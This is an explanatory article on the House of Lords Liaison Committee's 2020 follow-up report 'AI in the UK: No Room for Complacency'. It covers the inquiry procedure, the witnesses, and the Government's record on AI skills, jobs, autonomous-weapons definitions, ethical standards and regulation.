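# "AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency": the House of Lords Liaison Committee's 2020 report

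## The 2018 report and how the follow-up inquiry was run

*AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency* (the 2020 report) is a report on the British Government's policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The Liaison Committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, published it on 18 December 2020. The committee wanted to know how far ministers had carried out the recommendations of an earlier Lords inquiry, which had ended in April 2018 with *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* (the 2018 report). According to the accompanying announcement, the House of Lords' *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020), the committee credited the Government with setting up a range of advisory bodies but warned it against complacency. The committee called for national ethical standards for AI, a training course for regulators,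 a Chief Data Officer, and a Cabinet committee whose first job would be to commission a five-year AI strategy.

### What a Lords committee can do

Lords select committees are small groups of peers, typically 12, who look into an area of government policy in more depth than the whole House can (Randalls Monitoring, *Lords Special Inquiry Committees*, 2025). They invite written submissions, question witnesses in public and publish a report with recommendations. The Government must then reply in writing, and the House usually debates the report.

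A committee cannot oblige a minister to accept a recommendation, or to act on one that the Government has accepted. The Government can also be late in replying. Lord Shutt of Greetland, who chaired a committee that reported on 11 March 2014, recalled in evidence published by the UK Parliament that the Government was due to respond within two months. The response came on 30 June. But a committee can make ministers explain themselves in public, which is most useful when someone keeps asking.

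### The 2018 report

On 29 June 2017 the House appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to study the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired it, and the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* lists 12 other members. They worked for nine months, considered some 225 written submissions and held 22 sessions of oral evidence before publishing the report on 16 April 2018. That November, Clement-Jones told the House that the report made 74 recommendations, according to Hansard (2018), the official record of debates. He sorted them into five threads. The UK was a good place to develop AI, but smaller firms needed better access to data and growth capital, and the Government needed a national policy framework. AI developers and the datasets they use should be more diverse. Workers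 would have to retrain throughout their lives. Individuals should have more control over their data, and the large technology companies should not be able to monopolise it. Ethics ran through all of these threads, and the committee suggested five principles as the basis of a cross-sector code, but it did not ask for a new AI regulator.

The Government replied on 28 June 2018, and the Lords debated the report and the reply together on 19 November. Clement-Jones called the reply "a mixed scorecard". Ministers had accepted that public trust depended on an ethical approach, and had committed themselves to a national retraining scheme. But he thought the AI sector deal, a package of commitments agreed between Government, industry and universities, was only a start towards a national framework. He found the Department for Education defensive about skills, and said the Ministry of Defence was relying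 on a definition of autonomous weapons that no other country shared. He also asked when the new advisory bodies would be running and whether they would have the resources they needed. A standing committee could have called the minister back a year later to find out, but the AI committee no longer existed.

### A new way of following up

The committee no longer existed because it was a special inquiry committee (called an "ad hoc committee" until the 2019–20 session), which the House sets up to study one subject, usually for about ten months, and normally dissolves once it has reported. The chair is then left to chase the recommendations alone. Baroness Tyler of Enfield, who had chaired a committee on financial exclusion, told the Liaison Committee in July 2018 that she had written to ministers, met regulators and tried to get questions and debates in the House, all with "absolutely no secretariat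 support". She considered the lack of follow-up the system's greatest weakness. Her account is in the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Review of Investigative and Scrutiny Committees* (2018), an uncorrected transcript that neither members nor witnesses had the chance to correct.

Clement-Jones, who would become the first chair to use the new procedure, was a witness at the same hearing, less than three months after his own committee had reported. He wanted the responsible minister to appear before the reconvened committee as soon as the Government had published its response, and a regular update after one year. Baroness Tyler suggested that the Liaison Committee should co-opt the former chair for its follow-up work, and Clement-Jones thought this was a very good idea.

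The Liaison Committee was well suited to run the follow-up because it shares out resources among the other Lords committees, reviews their work and considers proposals for new special inquiries. Until then it had followed up old inquiries by letter. The July hearing was part of its 18-month review of the committee system, for which it heard 52 witnesses in 23 sessions, according to the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Review of investigative and scrutiny committees* (2020). The review appeared in July 2019 and the House agreed to it on 3 October.

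Lord McFall of Alcluith, the Senior Deputy Speaker and chair of the Liaison Committee, explained the new procedure to the House that day, in a speech printed in Hansard's *Review of Investigative and Scrutiny Committees (Liaison Committee Report)* (2019). At a convenient point after a special inquiry has reported, its former chair may ask the Liaison Committee for a follow-up. If the committee agrees, it co-opts the former chair and three other former members, holds a few evidence sessions and publishes a short report. The Government must respond to that report as it would to any other. Although the procedure gave the Lords no new power over what ministers did, it gave them a second round of public questioning and a second written reply some years later, when the Government had had time to keep the promises in its first reply or let them lapse.

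AI was the first subject to go through the procedure, although the follow-up began in the old way, by letter. On 30 January 2020 McFall sent the science minister more than thirty questions on the 2018 recommendations, on topics including data sharing, apprenticeships, school computing, patient records and weapons. The pandemic then began, and Amanda Solloway, by then the minister responsible, replied six and a half months later, on 14 August, with an apology of sorts for the wait. Solloway (2020) gave long answers, mostly lists of programmes and sums of money. One answer shows why the former chairs had wanted hearings. Asked what assessment the Government had made of its own data ethics centre, Solloway wrote that it was too early to make one, and the written format gave nobody the chance to ask when it would be possible.

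### One morning of hearings

The Liaison Committee took oral evidence by video link in three sessions on 14 October 2020. Clement-Jones joined it with four former colleagues from the AI committee, one more than McFall had described to the House: Lord Hollick, the Bishop of Oxford, Baroness Rock and Lord St John of Bletso. McFall opened each session and then handed over to Clement-Jones. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Decisions Document* (2020), its minute of the meeting, lists the subjects of the sessions and the nine witnesses.

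| Session | Witness | Post in October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 9.30am: present and predicted impact of AI | Professor Dame Wendy Hall | Regius Professor of Computer Science at Southampton |
| | Professor Michael Wooldridge | Programme Director for AI at the Alan Turing Institute; computer science professor at Oxford |
| | Dr Daniel Susskind | Fellow in Economics, Balliol College, Oxford |
| 10.15am: ethics, governance or regulation | Roger Taylor | Chair of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation |
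| | Carly Kind | Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute |
| | Simon McDougall | Deputy Information Commissioner |
| 11am: Government AI policy | Amanda Solloway MP | Minister for Science, Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) |
| | Caroline Dinenage MP | Minister for Digital and Culture, Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) |
| | Lorna Gratton | Director, Digital and Technology Policy, DCMS; co-head of the Office for AI |

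Gratton was a late addition, standing in for a colleague, Sana Khareghani.

Four public bodies come up repeatedly in the evidence and recommendations. The Office for AI, a unit shared by DCMS and BEIS, coordinated AI policy across government and acted as secretariat to the AI Council. The AI Council, a non-statutory committee of independent experts, advised ministers. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) advised the Government and regulators on the ethics and governance of data and AI. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, was the only one of the four that could enforce a law. The Ada Lovelace Institute is a research body that studies how data and AI affect society, and the Alan Turing Institute is the national research institute for data science and AI.

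The circle of people working on AI policy was small, and several of the committee's members declared other roles in it. In the first session (House of Lords Liaison Committee, *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2020), Clement-Jones declared that he was a consultant to the law firm DLA Piper and to the Council of Europe's committee on AI, and that he chaired the council of Queen Mary University and the board of Ombudsman Services. Hollick was a director of the engineering company Honeywell International, chaired the advisory board of a publicly funded AI project at the University of Bath and sat on an advisory board of the Royal Society. The Bishop of Oxford sat on the board of the CDEI and was working with the Ada Lovelace Institute on a project about data.

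The Bishop's interests bear most directly on the report. He later questioned the chair of one body and the director of the other, and the 2020 report recommended that the CDEI write national standards for AI. He declared both interests before asking his first question, and there is no sign that they altered the result, but they are relevant to anyone weighing that recommendation. The witnesses also had ties. Hall chaired the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose director gave evidence in the next session. She had also co-written the review that first proposed data trusts (arrangements in which an independent steward decides how others may use a body of data), which the committee wanted the Government to pursue.

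The 2018 inquiry had held 22 sessions, while the follow-up heard nine people in three sessions on a single morning. The first two sessions lasted 45 minutes each, and McDougall remarked in the second, transcribed in the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2020), that fully answering the opening question would take up all of his 45 minutes. The format left little time for detail, but it did suit some purposes. Clement-Jones could ask the first panel a question that his committee had asked three years earlier, about the biggest opportunities and risks of the next five years, and compare the answers. Wooldridge stood by his 2017 predictions. Ministers had to state the Government's position on the record to peers who knew the subject well.

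Checking whether the Government's programmes worked was harder. Two days before the hearings, the House of Lords published *AI in the UK* (2020), a notice that included the questions the committee was likely to ask, and by the start of the third session the ministers had agreed who would answer which. Baroness Rock pressed for specific details of where government was using AI effectively. The transcript of that session, the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2020), records Solloway's example of a system at the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency. The agency had grouped garages by their patterns of MOT tests (the annual roadworthiness check on cars), combined the result with each garage's disciplinary record and ranked garages by their risk of fraud. This was a good, concrete example, but Solloway gave no figure for the fraud the system had uncovered, and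 nobody from the agency was there to question.

None of the nine witnesses represented a company that builds or buys AI, a trade union or a local council, although the committee made recommendations about retraining workers and about local government's use of data. The 2020 report is therefore strong evidence of what ministers, regulators and a few well-placed experts thought in the autumn of 2020, but what it says about results rests largely on their testimony.

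Former members of the AI committee drafted the report, the Liaison Committee agreed it, and it was published just over nine weeks after the hearings. The Government replied on 22 February 2021 in Command Paper 390, which prints the committee's numbered conclusions in groups, with an answer under each. Dinenage and Solloway addressed the reply to Clement-Jones. Its title, DCMS's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), refers to a committee that had dissolved almost three years before. The 2019 review had recommended that the House should usually debate committee reports within three months of publication, but Clement-Jones opened the debate on this one on 25 May 2022, 17 months after it appeared (Hansard, 2022). The debate was held in Grand Committee, which meets away from the main chamber.

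## What had been done since 2018, and the dispute over jobs and weapons

By the summer of 2020, ministers could show the Liaison Committee respectable progress. The 2018 AI sector deal was worth £1 billion. In the letter of 14 August, Solloway listed the bodies that followed it: the Office for AI, the AI Council, the CDEI and NHSX, which dealt with health data.

The Government's case was strongest on training. Hall and Wooldridge had both called for more capacity in 2017, when, Wooldridge recalled, the country was "desperately short" of it. Since then ministers had funded 16 centres for doctoral training, to produce 1,000 new PhDs over five years, and £50 million of fellowships for leading researchers. They had also paid for 2,500 places on conversion courses, which are postgraduate degrees that bring people from other subjects into AI and data science. These courses were to start in September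 2020, with £10 million of scholarships for 1,000 students from underrepresented groups. Companies including DeepMind and BAE Systems were supporting a separate master's programme, which had created just over 70 places. An £84 million National Centre for Computing Education offered free training to up to 8,000 secondary school teachers. In the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), Wooldridge called the doctoral centres and related schemes "exactly the right thing to do".

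The Government was also changing how public bodies bought and understood AI. The Office for AI had sent an official to the World Economic Forum's technology centre in San Francisco to help write procurement guidelines. It tested them with the business department and published them in June 2020. The Competition and Markets Authority had built a data unit of about 25 people. They were using machine learning to rank documents by relevance in merger cases, partly so that they would understand such systems when companies used them.

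Solloway opened the ministers' session by citing the UK's third place, behind the United States and China, in Tortoise Media's Global AI Index. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020) for that session shows that Solloway credited home-grown researchers, a healthy start-up scene and the country's history in computing. The UK had all of these before 2018, so the ranking is weak evidence that the policies since then had worked. The training figures are better evidence of what the Government did, although in October 2020 they counted places and plans, and the first conversion students had been enrolled for a few weeks at most.

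### The committee's verdict

The committee accepted much of this. It commended the Government for "establishing a considered range of bodies" to advise it, and asked for more and better coordination between them. The table sorts the main items by their progress by December 2020, based on the committee's conclusions and ministers' answers.

| Progress | Item | Position in December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
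| Done | Advisory bodies | The Office for AI, the CDEI and the AI Council all existed |
| Done | International membership | The UK was a founder member of the Global Partnership on AI |
| Partly done | Advanced AI skills | New doctoral and master's places, but too few people to teach the courses, according to Hall |
| Partly done | General digital skills | Many schemes, but around 10% of adults had not been using the internet in 2018 |
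| Partly done | Expertise among regulators | The ICO had published guidance; other regulators still had much to learn |
| Partly done | Data trusts | Three early pilots in 2019; the committee wanted faster work |
| Not done | Cross-sector ethical code | Guidance for the public sector only |
| Not done | Chief Data Officer | Post vacant |
| Not done | Definition of autonomous weapons | No alignment with other countries |
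| Not done | Global summit | No plan for one |

Even the completed measures had taken time. Hall and Jérôme Pesenti had recommended an AI Council in their 2017 review of the industry. The Government had agreed by the end of that year to set one up, but it did not announce the members until May 2019. The 2020 House of Lords report called the reason for the delay unclear, and ministers did not give one in their reply.

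Once appointed, the Council made a slow start. Solloway wrote in a letter that it had met once formally, on 9 September 2019, and once informally, on 5 December, during the election period, but elsewhere in the letter mentioned another meeting on 9 March 2020, after which the pandemic interrupted its working groups. The Council therefore met at most three times in the 15 months after the Government named its members. But by the October hearing it had drafted the AI Roadmap, its recommendations for a national strategy.

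Solloway said it was "too early" to assess the CDEI. The letter instead listed the CDEI's publications, and gave early April 2020 as the publication date of a formal report on algorithmic bias. In February 2021, DCMS was still describing the CDEI's report on that subject as recent. The committee had also asked how Parliament would learn what happened to £200 million for a new generation of AI leaders. Solloway replied that UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency, could provide figures on request but did not routinely report on such programmes.

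At the end of the first session, Clement-Jones asked the three experts to say in one word whether the UK was as internationally competitive as it had been at the time of the original inquiry. Susskind and Wooldridge said no, and Hall said yes. Clement-Jones promised to "unpack that at a future date" and time ran out, so the record doesn't include a direct explanation of why they disagreed, though their earlier answers give some idea. Hall had reported that foreign students were still arriving to study AI, even from China and during the pandemic. Wooldridge, who spent much of his time trying to recruit top researchers to Oxford, thought the country's reputation had "taken a bit of a battering". Both answers are compatible with the UK's third place in the index, since a country can fall further behind the leaders and keep its rank.

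### Would the pandemic speed up automation?

The original inquiry had heard estimates that AI put between 10% and 50% of jobs at risk. When Hollick asked for an update, Susskind argued that the pandemic had probably made the threat worse, for two reasons.

One reason was the recession. Susskind said that firms tend to automate in downturns and that in the United States about 88% of the losses of middle-skilled jobs in recent decades had come within a year of a recession, though the pattern was weaker in other countries. The other reason was the virus. Machines do not fall ill or have to self-isolate, so employers had a new motive to replace people. Government wage support was weakening that motive in the UK, where the state had at one point paid up to 80% of the wages of as many as 9.4 million workers, but the support would end. Susskind worried most about low-paid workers. Their jobs had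 resisted automation because they involved dealing with people face to face or working with their hands indoors, but the virus spread in those same conditions, and these workers could not do their jobs from home as office workers could.

Hall doubted that automation would happen so fast, because the same recession had left many firms without the money for it. Some companies were "not even digital, let alone using AI", and earlier forecasts had already proved too fast. She concluded that the pandemic had both sped up automation and slowed it down. Hall was more worried about skills, and thought the country was "nowhere near ready", partly because it was trying to train people for jobs that did not exist yet.

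Wooldridge leaned towards Hall's view, citing radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, had suggested that hospitals might as well stop training radiologists. Wooldridge guessed that no radiologist had since lost a job to AI, because reading X-rays is only part of the work. But he expected AI to threaten jobs that consist of simple decisions about forms, and he was "not at all optimistic" about the prospects of call centre workers who follow a script over the next 10 to 20 years.

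Susskind offered a plausible mechanism but little British evidence. Hall and Wooldridge had a better record of past forecasts to draw on, but slow adoption up to 2020 could not show how long it would stay slow. The committee concluded that there was "no clear sense" of what AI would do to jobs, but it did take a side on the scale of job losses. The House of Lords announcement repeated almost word for word Wooldridge's remark that AI would not necessarily make huge numbers of people redundant, and left out the end of his sentence, "but it will make people redundant".

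### What the committee asked for on jobs, and what it got

The committee asked the AI Council to identify the industries most at risk and the skills those industries lacked. It also called for a specific training scheme to help people work alongside AI and automation.

Ministers replied by citing research by the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which suggested that around 7.5% of jobs could be at high risk of automation. They also cited a World Economic Forum forecast that new technology would displace 75 million jobs worldwide between 2018 and 2022 but create 133 million.

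Neither figure addressed the committee's concern. The 7.5% dated from March 2019, according to a footnote in the Government's reply, so it could not show whether the pandemic had raised the risk. The forecast covered the whole world, and more than half of its period had passed by the time ministers quoted it. A global surplus of new jobs also does not show that British workers who lose their jobs could do the new ones. The committee had already sought newer British figures, asking in January 2020 when the ONS would update its 2017 assessment of the country's employment prospects. Solloway replied in a footnote that the ONS had produced that analysis once, at the Cabinet Office's request, and had not repeated it. In the letter, Solloway offered different work on automation in England instead.

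The rest of the reply listed programmes. Adults would have a right to free college courses and more flexible loans, and the £2.5 billion National Skills Fund would help people back into work or into better-paid jobs. Another 62 courses were being added to the online Skills Toolkit, and there was £8 million for digital boot camps (short, intensive courses), along with new AI apprenticeships. There is a case for this approach, because if nobody knows which jobs will go, a general right to retrain protects workers whatever the cause of their job loss. Ministers said they would help people adapt to automation as they would to any other change in the labour market.

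But this does not answer what the committee asked. Ministers did not say whether they accepted the case for a dedicated scheme. Nor did they say whether the AI Council would look for the industries at risk, only that they were considering the Council's Roadmap, which had a section on skills. The listed programmes aimed most directly at AI were the doctorates, master's courses and apprenticeships, which prepare people for careers in AI. The committee was asking about people whose existing jobs AI would change, and a conversion degree is not much use to the low-paid workers Susskind had described.

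The argument had changed little by the time the Lords debated the report in May 2022. According to Hansard, Clement-Jones welcomed the new lifelong loan entitlement but called the boot camps and local skills partnerships underfunded and "only a patchwork". Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative who had sat on the original committee, was less worried about a shortage of jobs than about people being unprepared for new ones. Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, speaking for the Government, did not announce a survey of vulnerable industries. He pointed to 2,000 more scholarships for the conversion courses and 1,000 more PhD places, which again added to the supply of specialists.

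The AI Council can no longer do the job because the Government disbanded it, as Hall later told another Lords committee (Computer Weekly, *Experts call for government to look beyond AI safety*). On 14 April 2026 she appeared on the opening panel of a Commons inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). In 2020 she had said it was still unclear how automation would develop, and MPs were trying to find out more than five years later.

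### A definition of autonomous weapons

The dispute over weapons began with the definition of "autonomous". In 2018 the Ministry of Defence reserved the term for machines able to understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no existing weapon could do. Other countries used much less demanding definitions. British officials could therefore say that the UK had no plans for autonomous weapons and mean something quite different from what their foreign counterparts understood. Army Technology reported that the 2018 committee warned the country could find itself "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory", and wanted a definition the same as, or similar to, the one used elsewhere. The committee asked for a panel of military and AI experts to agree the new wording, according to *Lords AI committee*, a commentary by Article 36, a group that campaigns for human control over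 weapons.

In August 2020 Solloway refused to change the UK's definition of autonomous weapons. The UN group that discusses these weapons had not agreed on a definition, so there was "no common standard against which to align". Three months later the Prime Minister announced an Autonomy Development Centre to speed up military research on AI. The committee responded that the centre's first priority must be to bring the British definition into line with those of international partners.

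In February 2021 ministers gave a different answer, saying that the Ministry of Defence had no operative definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems.

The two replies can more or less be reconciled. The ministry had used several definitions of autonomous *systems*, a category that includes unarmed drones and software, mainly to tell them apart from automated ones. It had recently accepted NATO's definitions, in which an automated system follows fixed rules to a predictable result, while an autonomous one decides how to reach a goal and may do so unpredictably. None of these is a definition of an autonomous weapon. On this reading, Solloway had refused to change a weapons definition that the ministry did not think it had. It is still odd that both replies cited the lack of a common standard in the same words, in August as the reason for keeping a definition and in February to help explain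 why there was none.

Ministers also supplied a table comparing definitions. NATO's entry for weapons was blank. The others, in simpler words, were these.

| State or body | Definition of an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No operative definition |
| United States | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator |
| France | It has no human supervision and no link to the chain of command, and it targets and fires without human approval |
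| Non-Aligned Movement (states that speak jointly at the UN talks) | It can select and engage a target without a human's direct control or supervision |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | It can select and attack targets without human intervention |

The differences affect which weapons count as autonomous. A ship's gun that finds and fires on incoming missiles by itself, while a sailor watches and can switch it off, is an autonomous weapon under the American and Red Cross definitions. It is not one under the French definition, because the sailor is supervising it, and the Non-Aligned Movement's wording probably excludes it for the same reason. So the Government was right that the committee's "international partners" did not share one definition. But every definition in the table depends on whether a machine picks its target and attacks without a human, so the UK could have adopted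 that shared criterion and then argued about supervision.

Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, said in the 2022 debate that this part of the Government's reply alone justified the word "complacency" in the report's title. He also repeated the original committee's view that the subject deserved its own inquiry, which a new Lords committee on AI in weapon systems later held. That committee was surprised that the UK still had no operational definition, according to the UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*. One of the committee's witnesses, Professor Christian Enemark, thought the Government would rather have a policy on "AI-enabled" weapons than on autonomous ones.

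The ministry told that committee that a narrow definition could soon be out of date and might hinder international talks. The peers replied that other states had written flexible definitions, and drafted two of their own. Airforce Technology reported that a "fully" autonomous system would find, choose and attack its targets with lethal force and need nothing more from an operator, while a "partially" autonomous one would make some of those decisions itself, to a degree that could vary. Two categories deal with the ship's gun more sensibly than a single threshold, because they allow for weapons that make some of these decisions while a person makes the others.

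Ministers replied in March 2024 that the ministry was already proceeding with caution, as the committee had urged, and that the priority was to maximise military capability, Computer Weekly reported. When the Lords debated the reply on 19 April, Lord Lisvane and Clement-Jones were among those who pressed for a definition. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), the minister answered that international humanitarian law already governed these weapons, so defining them would not make their use any more lawful. He added that hostile states might use a definition to restrict legitimate research by responsible ones, and rejected a swift international agreement on the weapons as "a gift to our adversaries".

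That was the Conservative Government's position three months before it lost office. The policy had barely changed since 2020, but ministers had changed their justification for it. They first said that the UK could not align with others until those others agreed on a definition, and later said that a definition would do harm. The later argument is more serious, since it would still apply if every ally used the same definition. It is also harder to test, because it rests on a prediction about how adversaries would behave in negotiations.

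### A summit and a visa

The 2018 committee had also wanted the Government to host a global summit in London, where states, companies, academics and civil society would work out a common framework for ethical AI. Asked in 2020 whether one was planned, Solloway pointed to London Tech Week, an annual technology industry event that was "open to all countries". Solloway's letter added that the UK had signed up to the AI principles of the G20 and of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Signing up to these principles was a real commitment, but London Tech Week was a trade event and no substitute for a meeting of governments.

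The Government held such a meeting in November 2023, at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there. The meeting was mainly about the safety of the most advanced AI models, a narrower subject than the ethical framework the peers had proposed. But it showed that the UK could bring rival powers together to discuss AI, as the peers had suggested more than five years earlier.

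On visas, Wooldridge had warned that top researchers could work anywhere and would avoid a country that sent "foreigners are not welcome" messages. Dinenage told the committee that the points-based immigration system due in January 2021 would favour people with scientific and technical skills. The committee nevertheless said that it would be a cause for great concern if the UK became, or even appeared, less welcoming to researchers.

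In their reply, published on 22 February 2021, ministers described the Global Talent visa, which had no cap on numbers, required no job offer and gave scientists a faster route to settlement. These were substantial concessions, but they were not a response to the committee, which reported ten months after the visa opened on 20 February 2020. Ministers nevertheless wrote that the route "will open on 20 February".

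Ministers also cited a survey of AI researchers in which 35% named the UK as a place they were likely to work within three years, second only to the United States at 58%. Nearly 70% of researchers based in the United States called visa and immigration problems serious there, and 44% said the same of the UK. The UK's figure is better than that of the United States, but still high for a country trying to look welcoming.

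The reply also promised that British researchers would have access to Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, on equal terms with those in member states. In May 2022 Clement-Jones told the Lords that there was still no agreement on this and that universities remained worried about research visas. The UK joined the programme in January 2024.

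## Ethical standards, regulation and the public's data

Neither ministers nor the committee wanted a general law on AI in 2020. The 2018 inquiry had rejected blanket AI-specific rules and preferred to let each existing regulator deal with AI in its own field, and the committee kept to that position. Under this sector-led approach, for example, the Financial Conduct Authority watches how banks use AI, and the ICO steps in wherever a system handles personal data. In the House of Lords Liaison Committee's transcript of the ministers' session, Gratton defended the approach because the sectors "have the best understanding of what is needed".

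That argument is reasonable, because a mistake that hardly matters in recommending films could be fatal in reading a cancer scan, and a health regulator knows the difference. But the law firm CMS, commenting on the House of Lords report, found it unclear what evidence the peers had for concluding that cross-cutting rules could not yet work. The approach also needs someone to look for uses of AI that no regulator covers. When Clement-Jones asked for early candidates, Gratton had no specific thoughts. The CDEI's *AI Barometer*, published in June 2020, looked for such gaps in five sectors, including criminal justice and energy, and the committee thought policymakers could make better use of it.

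Without a law, ministers relied mostly on guidance, which organisations could ignore, but the committee wanted national standards and regulators trained to apply them. It also wanted the Government to explain what it did with people's data.

### A code for every sector

The 2018 committee had suggested five principles for an ethical code:

1. AI should serve the common good and benefit humanity.
2. AI should be intelligible and fair.
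3. Nobody should use AI to diminish the data rights or privacy of individuals, families or communities.
4. All citizens have a right to an education that lets them flourish alongside AI.
5. Nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

The CDEI, with help from the AI Council and the Alan Turing Institute, was to turn these into a working code for companies and public bodies "with a degree of urgency". Clement-Jones had high hopes for it. He said in UK Parliament's announcement of the 2018 report, *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords committee*, that the country could "lead the international community in AI's ethical development".

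The CDEI had not produced the code by 2020, but Carly Kind of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the committee that organisations around the world had published 100 sets of ethical guidelines since the first inquiry began. The committee did not think companies' own codes were enough, because they differed from one another and nobody could enforce them.

The Government's guidance was more substantial. Solloway described a guide by the Alan Turing Institute that gave officials values to consider when planning an AI project, principles for carrying it out and a procedure for checking that they had followed both. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the Prime Minister on ethics in public office, had suggested that the Government promote the guide widely. But the guide was for the public sector, and the peers wanted a framework that any developer could apply, the public could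 understand and other countries might copy.

The committee asked the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to publish national standards in two frameworks. One would cover the development of AI, including prejudice and bias, and the other its use by policymakers and businesses. The split is practical because developers and users can cause different problems. A developer who trains a recruitment tool on a firm's past hiring decisions may build the firm's old prejudices into it, and the employer may be unable to detect them. An employer can also use a sound tool to reject applicants without anyone reading their applications, which the developer can't prevent.

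The technology trade body techUK, in its summary of the House of Lords report, said the CDEI would first need to map existing standards to avoid duplicating them. Roger Taylor, the CDEI's chair, had raised a harder problem at the hearings, saying that there were many definitions of bias and that any algorithm would fail at least one of them. For example, a bank that wants to treat two groups of borrowers equally could approve the same share of applicants from each group, or it could try to make its errors equally common in each, both in refusing reliable borrowers and in accepting unreliable ones. If the groups repay their loans at different rates, no useful system can do both. A national standard would have to choose a definition for each kind of decision or tell organisations how to choose one and justify it. Taylor favoured openness about the choice, and a standard could at least require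 that.

In its reply, DCMS neither accepted nor rejected the request. It cited the public-sector guidance that the committee had just found insufficient, and said ministers were still considering the CDEI's future. The functions they had in mind were monitoring AI, working with partners and testing possible interventions; setting standards was not among them. The one new promise was that the Government Digital Service would explore a way to make public bodies more open about the algorithms they used to help make decisions.

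The Government kept that promise in November 2021, when it published an algorithmic transparency standard, a template in which a public body records what a tool does, why the body uses it, what data it uses and how staff oversee it. Using the standard was voluntary at first. In February 2024 ministers said they would make it mandatory for central government departments, though it would remain voluntary for councils.

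In February 2020, the Committee on Standards in Public Life recommended that the CDEI become an independent body with a basis in law, but that never happened. Its board of outside advisers ended in September 2023, and in February 2024 the Government renamed the remaining team the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Liaison Committee had wanted the CDEI to be unafraid to challenge unethical uses of AI by other governments and organisations, which is difficult for a team inside a ministry.

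### Whether existing law was enough

Lord Hollick asked ministers whether an ethical framework for AI should have the force of law. Dinenage thought the existing legal instruments were "sufficient for now". Data protection law already protected people, and anyone delivering public services had to comply with the public sector equality duty. This duty requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people who share characteristics such as race, sex or disability.

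Simon McDougall of the ICO had given the House of Lords Liaison Committee a similar answer earlier that morning. He said most of the difficult cases involved personal data, so the ICO could already deal with them, and he did not see "a really big gap". Data protection law required organisations to assess risky projects in advance and restricted fully automated decisions. McDougall also thought AI might resemble cybersecurity, where most of the breaches the ICO dealt with came from basic errors such as unpatched servers. If so, getting organisations to follow the existing rules would do more good than writing new ones.

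Kind did not want to rush into legislation either, but was more critical of the status quo, arguing that self-regulation had failed to secure accountability or public trust. Members of the public told the Ada Lovelace Institute "time and time again" that they would trust a technology only if someone outside the organisation oversaw it. Kind's example of good practice was the ethics committee of West Midlands Police, which included lay members.

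Kind also cited facial recognition, for which the Court of Appeal had found the legal framework insufficient two months earlier. That case, brought against South Wales Police, partly supports both sides. The judges found that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where to put the cameras, that the force had not properly assessed the risks to people's data, and that it had breached the equality duty, a protection Dinenage had mentioned to the committee. Existing law was strong enough to stop the force, but only after it had scanned the faces of a great many people and one of them had sued.

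This was close to Kind's main complaint, that organisations were "beta testing" their systems on the public. Kind wanted some check before release and cited Canada, which required public bodies to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before buying or deploying a system. Officials answer a questionnaire about the planned system and its likely effects. The answers produce a score, and the higher the score, the more safeguards the department must put in place, such as outside review or a human making the final decision.

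The British transparency standard is weaker because it does not grade a system's risks or tie safeguards to the grade, though it does usefully tell the public that the system exists. Clement-Jones tried to fix this with a private member's bill in 2024, which would have made public authorities carry out their own impact assessments. Private members' bills rarely become law without the Government's support.

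Parliament has since loosened one of the rules McDougall relied on. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make significant automated decisions about people in more circumstances, as long as they offer safeguards such as a way to contest the result.

### A course for the regulators

A sector-led system depends on regulators who understand AI. Taylor said that the ICO and the Financial Conduct Authority were moving quickly, but that others had "much more to do". The committee recommended that the ICO develop a training course with the CDEI, the Office for AI and the Alan Turing Institute to give every regulator's staff a grounding in the risks and proper use of AI and public data. It wanted the course running by July 2021, with the Office for AI monitoring how many regulators took part.

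That gave the ICO about seven months. Ministers took two of those months to reply that a working group of 32 regulators and other organisations would discuss the idea. A sub-group chaired by the ICO would look for gaps and consider training needs. DCMS wrote that this "may result" in a course, but only after the group had consulted the regulators about their needs. The regulators, who were members of the working group, would report to it on their own uptake of any course.

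It made sense to ask regulators what training they needed before designing it. But ministers neither rejected the July deadline nor set a new one, so it lapsed. Meanwhile, the three regulators most involved in digital markets, the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom, had set up a forum to coordinate their work. The forum was useful to them, but they were not the regulators that most needed basic training.

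In July 2022, a year after the deadline, the Alan Turing Institute published a study of how ready regulators were for AI. It proposed a shared hub of expertise for all of them. In February 2024 the Government announced £10 million to help regulators build up their skills and tools. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee on human rights still listed regulators' resources and technical expertise among the limits of the system.

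### What the public knew

The report cited a 2020 survey by the business department, which found that 28% of people felt positive about AI, 20% felt negative, 44% felt neither and 8% did not know. Dinenage told the peers that people were "deeply suspicious of some parts of AI" while using other parts without thinking about it, and pointed to an AI Council group devoted to "getting the narrative about AI right".

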